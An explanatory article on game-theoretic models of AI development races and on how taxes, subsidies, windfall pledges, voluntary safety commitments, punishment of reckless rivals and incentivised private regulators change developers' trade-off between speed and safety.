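# Reducing Risk in AI Races with Taxes, Subsidies and Information-Sharing Agreements

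## How a race raises risk and what a remedy can change

In a technology race, the developer who reaches a goal first, or performs best, gains most of the prize. Companies and states that build artificial intelligence (AI) are in such a race if each expects the first very powerful system to bring its owner a lasting lead in profits or military strength. The race becomes a safety problem because careful work takes staff, computing power and time that a developer could spend on getting ahead. Since 2013, economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this trade-off between safety and speed. These models are the basis for much of the case for and against taxing unsafe development, subsidising safe development or having rivals share information.

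In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026), acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

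### Two developers

Alder and Birch are two invented companies in an AI race. Alder is ahead, so it is the leader and Birch is the laggard, and the distance between them is the capability gap. Both face a safety–performance trade-off because whatever they spend on safety they cannot spend on winning.

The trade-off between speed and safety predates AI. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recall that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay the atomic bomb for more calculations and tests. The Manhattan Project team showed that ignition was improbable, though Teller and others worried until after the first test. The government continued partly because it did not know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said that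 he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

If Alder wins with an unsafe system and the system causes a disaster, Birch suffers too, and so do people who had no part in the race. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. Alder weighs its own loss when it decides how careful to be, but leaves out most of the loss to everyone else.

How hard Alder and Birch compete depends partly on enmity, which measures how much worse a safe win by Birch is for Alder than a safe win of its own. At an enmity of 0, Alder does not mind who wins. At 1, it regards a safe win by Birch as no better than a disaster.

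Decisiveness also matters: it is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues write the chance that developer *i* beats developer *j* as

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where k is a developer's performance after it has paid for safety, m is decisiveness, and e here is the base of natural logarithms. A developer with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and more than 99% if m is 50. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. A little safety given up then buys a lot of extra chance of winning.

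### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

This literature begins with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models any number of teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. The team with the highest score always wins, which amounts to unlimited decisiveness.

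The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own system works and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e now stands for enmity. Everyone receives 0 in a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose Alder and Birch know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. If Alder's safety level is s, Birch can win only by setting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to Birch. Staying behind and hoping that Alder's system works is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

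s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s > Δ/e.

Alder wants to win as safely as it can, so it lowers its safety only to Δ/e. If the gap Δ is at least as large as the enmity e, Alder can win with total safety.

Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45. If Alder tried for total safety, Birch would get 0.1 by staying behind and almost 0.55 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.55 and winning. Birch would overtake, so Alder has to lower its safety. At a safety level of 0.8, Birch still prefers to overtake, which is worth 0.35 to it, against 0.08 for staying behind. Birch no longer gains by overtaking once Alder's safety falls to 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, where either choice is worth 0.05 to Birch. Alder then wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. With a gap of only 0.09, Alder's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%.

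Both companies are worse off as a result. If both had kept to total safety, Alder would have got 1 and Birch 0.1. In the equilibrium with the wider gap, they can expect 0.5 and 0.05. But a promise alone would not keep them safe, since Birch could raise its payoff from 0.1 to nearly 0.55 by breaking it. Although Birch never builds anything in the equilibrium, its readiness to undercut Alder is enough to reduce Alder's safety.

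Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over all the gaps that chance might produce. For two teams with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.9, their formula gives a 63% chance of disaster. Lowering enmity to 0.5 reduces this to 42%. With enmity back at 0.9, having five teams raises it to 81%. Raising μ to 2, so that skill matters more relative to corner-cutting, lowers the original two-team figure to 38%. The researchers therefore suggested building trust between rivals, encouraging teams to merge, and steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gains little.

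### What a remedy can change

A remedy can change the cost of cutting corners, the reward for safety, the size of the prize, the gap between competitors, or what they know about each other. It can also reduce the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. AI researchers call this extra cost a safety tax or alignment tax, though no government collects it. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it through better methods.

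The size of the safety tax depends on the technology. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, point out that it can be small or absent where customers reject unsafe products, as they probably would with self-driving cars. *Racing to the Precipice* fixes the tax at one for one.

A corrective tax is a real government charge, meant to make a developer pay for the harm or risk it imposes on others. It leaves the safety tax unchanged and raises the cost of cutting corners. Suppose a government charges the winner a tenth of the prize multiplied by the risk it took, or 0.1 × (1 − s). In the race between Alder and Birch, with the gap at 0.45, this charge makes overtaking worth less to Birch and raises Alder's equilibrium safety from 0.5 to 0.595. Penalties for unsafe development also raise the cost of cutting corners.

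Subsidies raise the reward for safety, but their effect depends on who receives them. If the government instead pays a bonus of 0.1 × s to the winner alone, Alder's safety falls to 0.495. The bonus rewards safety but also makes winning more valuable, and in this case the second effect is slightly stronger.

Shrinking the prize reduces risk by lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the same game by letting developers pledge a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because the loser also values some of what the winner gives away. Suppose Alder and Birch both pledge half, and regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity effectively falls from 0.9 to about 0.56, and Alder's safety rises to 0.8.

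There is some reason to think the contest for the prize matters more than the externality, which arises because each company bears only part of the danger its speed adds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies and compares it with a common rule, a limit binding all three equally. In the main scenario, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and the common rule cuts it to 4.1%. The contest accounts for 65% of that difference, averaged over the two orders in which the contest and the externality can be removed. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the contest's share is 44%. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not estimates of the risk, and the contest's share changes with the assumed risk, so there is reason to be cautious about relying on either percentage.

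Any help that reaches one developer more than another changes the gap between them. An extra 0.18 of capability for Alder raises its safety to 0.7, while the same help for Birch lowers Alder's safety to 0.3. In a more detailed model where developers buy computing power, Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, but a smaller one can make it more likely.

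A wider gap between rivals is not always safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a moderately hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. When enmity is high, however, a larger gap goes with more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that line of work.

Developers can share information about their capabilities or share the technology itself. Revealing capabilities changes what competitors know, and models give different results on whether that helps, while sharing technology changes the gap between leader and laggard. *The IAEA Solution* examines a technology-sharing pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader hands over other discoveries in return. Jensen and colleagues trace that idea to the success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear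 weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

The agreements companies had made by late 2026 had little effect on any of these quantities. On September 29, the chipmaker Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not address speed. Gan grants that the audits could lower risk by increasing safety effort, but in that model each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

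### How far to trust the models

These results all rest on assumptions. A gap of 0.45 corresponds to no particular number of months, and the enmity between two companies has no measured value. The models can show whether a remedy raises or lowers risk if the assumptions hold, but some of those assumptions are strong. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety only once, the best performer always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues listed several possible refinements but judged the simple version good enough to give useful insights.

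Whether a large enough danger makes rivals stop depends on a model's assumptions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even a large danger does not stop them, because the loss from a catastrophe enters every competitor's payoff identically and cancels out of the decision to wait or deploy. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached nearly the opposite result. Their two firms watch each other and can slow down, pause or restart at any time, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. A leader that pauses lets safety research catch up and so protects its own future income. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, even though its payoffs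 for winning and losing safely have the same form as those in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Which of these models applies depends on whether the real competitors can see each other's progress and react to it, so anyone using the models to choose a remedy should check this first.

There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how to encourage or enforce safety measures across different developers as an evidence gap. The closest thing to a test is the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where participants chose between safe and unsafe development while watching an opponent do the same. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Birch behaves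 the same way, though the players were individuals who weren't responsible for a company or country.

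## Judging whether a race needs correcting

A dangerous race does not always need correcting. If the risk is high enough, developers may take precautions to protect themselves, and if it is low enough, the benefits of developing AI sooner may outweigh it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a model to find the cases in between, where competition drives developers into a choice that leaves all of them worse off.

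### A race in rounds

In this model, Alder and Birch start level. The winner must complete W steps, and each developer plays either SAFE or UNSAFE in each round. Playing SAFE costs c in precautions and moves the developer forward one step. Playing UNSAFE avoids that cost and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. If s is 1.5, a developer that always plays UNSAFE finishes a 100-step race in about 67 rounds.

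In each round, the two developers also share an income, b, from product sales in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize, B, and they split it if they finish together. A developer that has played UNSAFE throughout then faces a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it played UNSAFE only half the time, the probability is p/2.

Han and colleagues usually set the prize at 10,000 and the length of the race at 100 steps. The prize is then worth 100 per step, while the products bring in 4 per round, so a rough calculation can ignore the products. All payoffs are averages per round, so winning the same prize in two-thirds of the time counts as 1.5 times as good.

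| Alder plays | Birch plays | Alder's payoff per round | With s = 1.5 and p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | B/2W | 50 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | about 0 | about 0 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | (1 − p)sB/W | 60 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | (1 − p)sB/2W | 30 |

At a 60% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. By cutting corners, Alder gets 60 instead of 50 if Birch is careful, and 30 instead of almost nothing if Birch cuts corners too. Birch faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by being careful.

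### The three zones

Safe development is better for the two of them together when B/2W is greater than (1 − p)sB/2W. This simplifies to

p > 1 − 1/s,

which is 33% when s is 1.5.

To find out what competition leads to, Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy whoever is doing well. They modelled 100 developers who meet in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its payoff with another's and tends to copy the other's strategy if it earns more. One strategy is risk-dominant over another if it is more likely to spread from a single developer to everyone else than the other strategy is. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better against a rival equally likely to play either.

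Against such a rival, SAFE earns B/2W half the time and almost nothing the other half. UNSAFE earns (1 − p)sB/W or (1 − p)sB/2W. SAFE comes out ahead when 1/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s),

which is 78% when s is 1.5.

These two lines divide the possible risks into three zones. Risks below 33% fall in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone. Unsafe development is better for the developers there, and they choose it, so a rule against it would be over-regulation. Risks above 78% fall in the compliance zone, where the danger is great enough for safe development to spread without a regulator. Risks from 33% to 78% fall in the dilemma zone, where everyone in the race would be better off if all developed safely, but unsafe development spreads anyway.

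The upper line is less secure than the lower one because it depends on developers copying one another. Even at a 90% risk, if Alder is sure that Birch will be reckless, it does better by being reckless too, since a small chance of the prize is better than almost no payoff. Recklessness by both is therefore still an equilibrium. Developers leave it only through repeated copying, and AI companies have not run a long series of races from which to learn which strategy works better.

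The threat of retaliation doesn't help either. Han and colleagues included a conditional strategy that starts with SAFE and then copies the rival's last move. In a short race this moves neither line, because the reckless developer gains a half-step lead in the first round and keeps it to the end. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), which tested punishments and rewards in the same kind of race, notes the contrast with most repeated games, where reciprocity does promote cooperation.

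*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people play a version of this game with s at 1.5 and maximum risks of 60%, which is inside the dilemma zone, and 90%, which is above it. The researchers had predicted safer play at 90% but found no significant difference between the two groups. Comparisons with a third group, at a 10% risk, point in opposite directions depending on the analysis. The participants risked only their own payoff from a short online game, so this is weak evidence about companies, but it doesn't support the idea that people switch to safe play once the risk passes 78%.

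### Which races the zones describe

More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With five developers and s at 1.5, the upper line rises from 78% to 94%, while the lower line stays at 33%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one reckless developer, and a reckless developer wins the race.

The zones also assume that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled the same race on networks where a few developers have many rivals and most have few, and found that unsafe development became much rarer at almost all levels of risk and speed. Almost nothing changed on a grid where each developer competes with four neighbours. A handful of companies selling similar models to the same customers is more like the original version of the race than these uneven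 networks, so it would be unwise to count on the same reduction in unsafe development at the frontier of AI.

In a very long race the problem reverses. Suppose the prize is a million steps away, so income from products matters more than winning it. With b at 4 and c at 1, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two reckless ones earn 2 each before accounting for risk, so the pair does better being reckless until the risk reaches 50%. But retaliation now works because so many rounds remain. If nobody ever catches and exposes unsafe developers, the conditional strategy beats recklessness at any risk above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, developers are therefore more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking.

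The case for correcting an AI race therefore depends on the prize for winning being much larger than the revenue earned during the race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, questions this premise. It points out that existing models focus on winner-takes-all races, and that AI development need not follow that pattern where institutions and markets favour cooperation.

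### Counting the harm to outsiders

The lower line of 33% also depends on the assumption that a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues tested one alternative, in which a careful rival also loses some or all of its payoff. This changed neither line in a short race, because a careful developer that has lost to a reckless one has almost no payoff left to lose. The test did not include harm to anyone outside the race.

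Their payoffs are easy to extend to outsiders, although Han and colleagues did not do so. Let e be the loss that one developer's disaster causes outsiders, as a multiple of what a developer earns when both are safe. (This e has nothing to do with enmity.) A safe developer then adds 1 to the total. A reckless one adds s if all goes well and subtracts e if it does not. Safe development is better for society when

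1 > (1 − p)s − pe, which rearranges to p > (s − 1)/(s + e).

When e is 0, this is the original line. With s at 1.5, raising e from 0 to 3.5 lowers the line from 33% to 10%. The upper line stays at 78% because no developer's payoff includes outsiders' losses.

A risk of 20% is in the innovation zone if only the reckless developer can lose. At this risk, Alder and Birch each earn 60 per round by being reckless and 50 by being safe, so recklessness gains each company 10. For each reckless company, outsiders can expect to lose 0.2 × 3.5 × 50, or 35. Alder and Birch would have no interest in an agreement to slow down, because both prefer the fast race. At risks between 10% and 33%, only someone who represents the outsiders has a reason to correct the race.

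The value of 3.5 is only an illustration. If a disaster cost outsiders 100 times what a safe developer earns, safe development would be better at any risk above about 0.5%. But outsiders may also benefit from getting the technology sooner. If they gain as much from a successful system as its developer does, and e is still 3.5, the threshold rises from 10% to about 15%.

Whether a race needs correcting also depends on the value of speed. If the prize were worth the same whenever it arrived, Alder and Birch would gain nothing by both hurrying, and safe development would be better for them at any risk above zero. The innovation zone exists only because early arrival is itself a benefit in the model.

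### When a disaster ends the race for both

In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, even a selfish firm has a reason to hold back, because a disaster ends both firms' profits. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is below 1. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. The hazard is the chance per year of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. Firms that race go at full speed, while firms that pace stay level with safety research and run no risk of disaster.

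A firm's profits grow at a rate α when it develops at full speed and shrink at a lower rate β when its rival does. Suppose α is 40% a year, β is 20% and a firm that paces develops at half speed. If Alder and Birch both race, their profits grow by 20% a year for as long as they survive. If both pace, their profits grow by 10% a year. Pacing therefore lowers each firm's growth by 10 percentage points, and both prefer pacing if the hazard of racing is more than 10% a year.

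Slowing down alone costs more. If Birch races whatever happens, Alder gives up half of its own 40% and gets nothing back from Birch, so it slows down only if the hazard is above 20%. For a constant hazard, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, and they give three regimes:

- Below 10%, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If Birch paced, Alder could do better by racing for good.
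- From 10% to 20%, both are equilibria. Each firm paces if it expects the other to respond by pacing, and races if it expects the other to race regardless.
- Above 20%, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not, because a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle regime, a small difference in payoffs can decide the outcome. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will never stop racing considers slowing down until the rival catches up. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the firm, in units of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing on. The firm keeps racing for a gain of 1.5%, although both firms would be better off pacing. Here the firms lack confidence in each other, so a regulator may not need to change their payoffs.

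Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 5% and 10%. At a hazard of 12% a year, where either outcome had been possible, pacing would then be the only one. Patience can also help if the hazard rises as capabilities pull further ahead of safety, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years of the race. With a constant hazard, patience does not change the cutoffs.

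Even in the highest-hazard regime, a leader whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and would be dangerous in the meantime. Hidden capabilities also make pacing harder to sustain. In an earlier paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again. When risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does, and poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition in which each holds out, hoping the other will stop first.

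The regime where firms only race can be dangerous for everyone else. A hazard of 8% a year falls in this regime and gives about a one-in-three chance of disaster within five years. Alder and Birch accept that risk because the extra profit is worth it to them. Fudenberg and Koh leave losses to society out of the firms' payoffs, and note that firms would pace more readily if they took those losses into account.

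In September 2026, Amodei publicly argued for pacing frontier AI development, and the leaders of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. One would expect this support from firms that believe they are in the middle regime or above it. But support is easy to voice, and a firm that meant to keep racing would also like its rivals to slow down.

### What a regulator would have to estimate

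Judging a race starts with estimating how much faster a developer can go by neglecting safety. Nobody has measured this for frontier AI, and the position of the lower line depends heavily on it. The table uses Han and colleagues' short race between two developers, and its third column shows the extension to outsiders.

| Speed advantage s | Safe is better above, if only the reckless developer loses | Safe is better above, if e = 3.5 | Competition selects safe above |
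|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 2% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 10% | 78% |
| 2 | 50% | 18% | 83% |

If precautions slow development only slightly, as in the top row, developers gain little by skipping them and the innovation zone nearly disappears.

The risk is even harder to estimate. With s at 1.5, the two risks that Gan assumed for full-speed development, 25% and 75%, fall on opposite sides of the 33% threshold. Han and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict until people have developed and widely adopted it. By then it may be hard to control.

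A regulator can still act on a rough estimate. As long as the risk is below the upper line, developers will be reckless if left alone, and the gain from making them safe rises in proportion to p. This means only the average of the regulator's estimates matters. A regulator who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 25% or 75% should decide as if it were 50%, which is well above the lower line even if no outsider is harmed.

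It also matters whether developers understand their own interests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing has large downsides and makes rivals more likely to race, and that people may overestimate its benefits. If that is right, better information might achieve some of what a penalty would.

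Wrongly leaving a race alone can do more harm than wrongly correcting it. Suppose a regulator forces Alder and Birch to be safe when the risk is 20% and a disaster would harm nobody else. Each loses 10 per round, and would lose only 25 even if there were no risk at all. If the regulator instead leaves them alone at a risk of 60%, each loses 20, and with e at 3.5 outsiders can expect to lose another 105 for each company. The loss from needless caution is limited by how much faster the developers could have gone and how much others would have gained from that speed, while the loss from needless risk grows with the size of the disaster. For a disaster on a national or global scale, this favours correcting the race even if the risk is probably small.

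A regulator who mistakes a long race for a short one adds caution where developers already have too much. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a regulator who overestimates the hazard may instead wait for companies to slow down by themselves while they go on racing. One who underestimates it may dismiss an agreement that the companies would have kept.

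## Penalising unsafe development without over-regulating

In the dilemma zone, a penalty can help by making recklessness less attractive than care. Han and colleagues tested this in their race model, where developers play SAFE or UNSAFE each round and a competitor imposes the penalty. If a careful developer sees that its rival played UNSAFE in the last round, it slows the rival down in the next round but loses some of its own speed. A real company might punish a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate with it.

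### Slowing down a reckless rival

Let Alder be careful and willing to punish, and let Birch be reckless. In the simplest case, punishment slows both companies by the same amount, a. Alder's speed falls from 1 to 1 − a and Birch's from s to s − a. Birch makes its first move at full speed, because Alder has nothing to punish yet, and then finishes a race of W steps after

r = (W − a)/(s − a)

rounds. As long as a is smaller than s, Birch still wins, but later, so its payoff per round is lower.

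For a large prize, punishing is risk-dominant over recklessness when

p > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

If a is 0, r equals W/s and the threshold is 1 − 1/(3s), the upper line of the dilemma zone. As a approaches s, r grows without limit and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/s, the lower line. (A larger r makes the condition easier to meet, though Han and colleagues mistakenly write that a smaller r does.) The table shows intermediate cases, with s at 1.5 and W at 100.

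| Slowdown a | Alder's speed | Birch's speed | Rounds until Birch wins | Punishing does better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 67 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 132 | 67% |
| 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 264 | 56% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | never | 33% |

At a 60% risk, Birch earns 60 per round against a careful rival that doesn't punish. If the rival punishes Birch with a slowdown of 0.75, this falls to 30, and with a slowdown of 1.125 it falls to 15. With the smaller slowdown, a reckless company equally likely to meet a punisher or another reckless company still averages 30, while a punisher averages 25. The larger slowdown cuts the reckless company's average to just under 23, so punishing becomes the better strategy.

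Alder was going to lose to Birch and get almost nothing, so it loses very little by giving up speed, or even going backwards, to delay Birch's win. This is why even inefficient punishment works here, whereas in most games about cooperation it has to harm the punisher much less than the offender. The result depends on the loser having almost nothing left to protect, and a company with a healthy business in second place would be less willing to damage itself. It also depends on the prize losing value over time. If the prize kept its full value however late it came, slowing both companies equally wouldn't deter Birch at all.

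Punishment doesn't remove recklessness permanently. Once everyone is careful, developers that would punish recklessness do no better than careful developers that wouldn't, so the punishers can gradually disappear. Recklessness then gives developers an advantage again and returns, until punishers spread once more.

A penalty that slows a company down might also provoke some of the behaviour it is meant to stop, because the company would then be behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players took more risks when they were behind, although the experiment didn't include punishment.

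### How this differs from a tax

Jensen and colleagues later described this as a study of a government that taxes unsafe development. The description is partly fair, because a tax and a slowdown both make recklessness less profitable, and both do harm where recklessness was the better choice. But it is misleading in other ways. The careful competitor gives up some of its own speed to punish, while the public or the industry would fund a tax authority. The competitor also sees every unsafe move without error, which a government could only approximate with audits and reports. Finally, a slowdown raises no revenue, whereas a government could spend the proceeds of a tax on safety research or return them to the industry.

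The slowdown is also the same size whatever the danger, so it isn't a corrective tax.

A follow-up paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), models something closer to a government. In one version, an outside institution such as the European Union slows reckless developers, and no competitor has to give up speed. But this version still assumes the institution can reach everyone in the race. Jensen and colleagues point out that governments may regulate too little because they want their own developers to outcompete foreign ones.

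### When punishment is cheap and strong

Punishment that slows both companies equally never pushes the threshold below the lower line, so it causes little over-regulation. Over-regulation becomes a problem when punishment slows the punisher much less than the offender. Suppose Alder slows itself by 0.3 to slow Birch by 1. Alder then moves at 0.7 and Birch at 0.5, so Alder wins the race after about 142 rounds. It gets the whole prize, worth 70 per round, compared with 50 if it shared the prize with another careful company.

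A risk of 20% is in the innovation zone, where both companies should be reckless if a disaster would harm nobody else. But if companies are equally likely to meet a punisher or a reckless company, punishers average 60 and reckless companies average 30, because a reckless company loses to every punisher. Punishers therefore spread, and would even if there were no risk. In general, a punisher overtakes a reckless company when the speed it takes from that company exceeds the speed it gives up by more than s − 1, which is 0.5 here.

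Reporting a rival or refusing to work with it probably sets a company back much less than it can delay the rival, so the case where punishing does little harm to the punisher is more realistic. In that case, Alder also has a commercial reason to punish, whether or not the rival is doing anything dangerous. Han and colleagues note that competitors may slow each other down for bad reasons, for instance through cyberattacks, but their model leaves such cases out.

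An institution that punishes every reckless company has a similar effect. If it reduces their speed by 1, two reckless companies earn at most 25 each, even with no risk of disaster. Both would do better to be careful, even when the benefits of speed exceed the danger.

This harm mostly disappears once outsiders bear some of the risk. In the earlier example, outsiders lose 3.5 times what a careful developer earns if there is a disaster. When the risk of disaster is 20%, making the companies careful brings a net gain of 25 per round for each company. At a 5% risk, each company gives up about 21 and outsiders save about 9, so the punishment still does more harm than good. With losses of this size, this is true only when the risk is below 10%.

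Han and colleagues justify leaving outsiders out by arguing that the risk from AI falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone at once. That is reasonable for a product that fails and ruins its maker, but much less so for the disasters that make people worry about an AI race.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) illustrates how much this matters with a hypothetical case involving large language models. The disaster risk is around 50%, and skipping precautions gives a fourfold speed advantage. These assumptions put the lower line at 75%, so regulation would mostly be over-regulation. Adding a loss to outsiders of 3.5, as before, moves the line to 40%, and the same regulation becomes worthwhile.

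Outsiders also gain nothing from a penalty that only delays a reckless winner. In the equal-cost case, if Birch stays reckless and wins in 132 rounds instead of 67, the chance of a disaster is still p. The penalty protects outsiders only if it makes Birch careful or causes Birch to lose.

### Punishing only broken promises

The follow-up's main proposal is to punish only companies that break a safety commitment they chose to make. Before the race, each company can offer to play SAFE throughout. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. If a signatory then plays UNSAFE, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A company that refuses to sign can play UNSAFE without punishment.

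Companies in this model can follow one of five strategies:

- Sign, be careful if the other signs too, and punish a rival that cheats.
- Sign and be careful on the same terms, but leave the punishing to others.
- Sign and cheat.
- Refuse to sign and be reckless.
- Refuse to sign and be careful anyway.

When an institution does the punishing, the first strategy drops out.

Signing is attractive because an honest signatory is careful only if its rival also signs. If the rival refuses, both are reckless. At a 60% risk, two honest signatories earn 50 each, less any small cost of committing. If either refuses, both earn 30. Alder therefore risks almost nothing by offering to sign and may gain 20. At a 20% risk, signing would give each company 50 instead of 60, so both refuse. Without cheating, signing is worthwhile when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is the lower line of the dilemma zone.

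The companies have to estimate the risk for this to work, but a regulator doesn't. If companies think a 60% risk is only 20%, they will refuse to sign. In the simulations by Han and colleagues, companies that take risks and refuse to sign dominate when the risk is low. Companies that sign and punish cheats dominate in the lower-risk part of the dilemma zone, and careful companies that don't sign dominate at higher risks.

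The punishment still has to be effective. At a 60% risk, if punishment slows the punisher and the cheat by 1 each, cheats and honest punishers do about equally well when each is equally likely to meet either type, with average payoffs of about 25. If the punisher loses only 0.3 in speed, it wins the race and the cheat gets almost nothing. Strong punishment that slows the punisher only a little is therefore useful when companies can avoid it by refusing to sign, although it caused over-regulation when it applied to everyone.

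The weakness of voluntary agreements is that companies sign only for their own benefit, so neither signs at risks between 10% and 33%, where only outsiders would gain. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that these agreements ignore harm to outsiders and can't replace government targets when such harm exists. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, recommends letting companies opt out without repercussion. That is good advice when companies bear the harm from their own failures, but otherwise it lets them opt out while other people bear the harm.

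Above 33%, signing can protect outsiders even though the companies aren't thinking of them. But the model covers only agreements between two companies. Han and colleagues expect similar results for larger groups and leave the details to future work.

### Giving regulators a reason to look

Penalties also require someone to look for unsafe development. Bova and colleagues studied this in a regulatory market, where the government sets safety targets and companies must hire private regulators to check that they meet them. A thorough regulator spends 1 more per company than a lax one. In the main example, a thorough regulator catches a reckless company 60% of the time, while a lax one never does. Companies know how thorough their regulator is before they decide how careful to be.

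In the dilemma zone, paying regulators a bounty of, say, 1.2 for each reckless company they catch doesn't keep them thorough. Companies there behave well under a thorough regulator, so that regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and is 1 worse off than a lax one. Regulators therefore become lax, and companies become reckless again. A larger bounty doesn't solve this, since a regulator that deters recklessness still has nobody to catch.

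Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every regulator 1.2 and takes the money back from any that miss a reckless company. A thorough regulator whose companies behave keeps 0.2 after its costs, while a lax one loses its payment and ends up with nothing. This makes it more profitable to be thorough than lax, but only if the government can discover what the regulators missed, so it still needs its own inspectors.

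The arrangement also limits over-regulation. When the risk is low enough that companies stay reckless even under a thorough regulator, that regulator often fails to detect recklessness and loses its payment. On average it is 0.57 worse off than a lax regulator, so it stops regulating thoroughly, whereas a government agency with the same detection rate would continue. In the simulations, such an agency removed recklessness from the whole dilemma zone but caused much more over-regulation at low risks.

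If unsafe development can also harm outsiders, it is less clear that regulators should give up so easily. Bova and colleagues found that once this harm is large enough, over-regulation is no longer an important concern and larger payments are justifiable. In their example, a payment above about 2.8 would keep regulators thorough even when companies remain reckless.

The best detection rate in their main model was about 60%, because a higher one deterred companies from taking risks that were worth taking. They assumed that a company that is caught slows to half the speed of a careful one. A lower detection rate would need a harsher penalty, but they doubt that governments could shut a powerful company out of the market. Their example is Microsoft, which has faced legal action for anti-competitive behaviour but still operates in the same markets.

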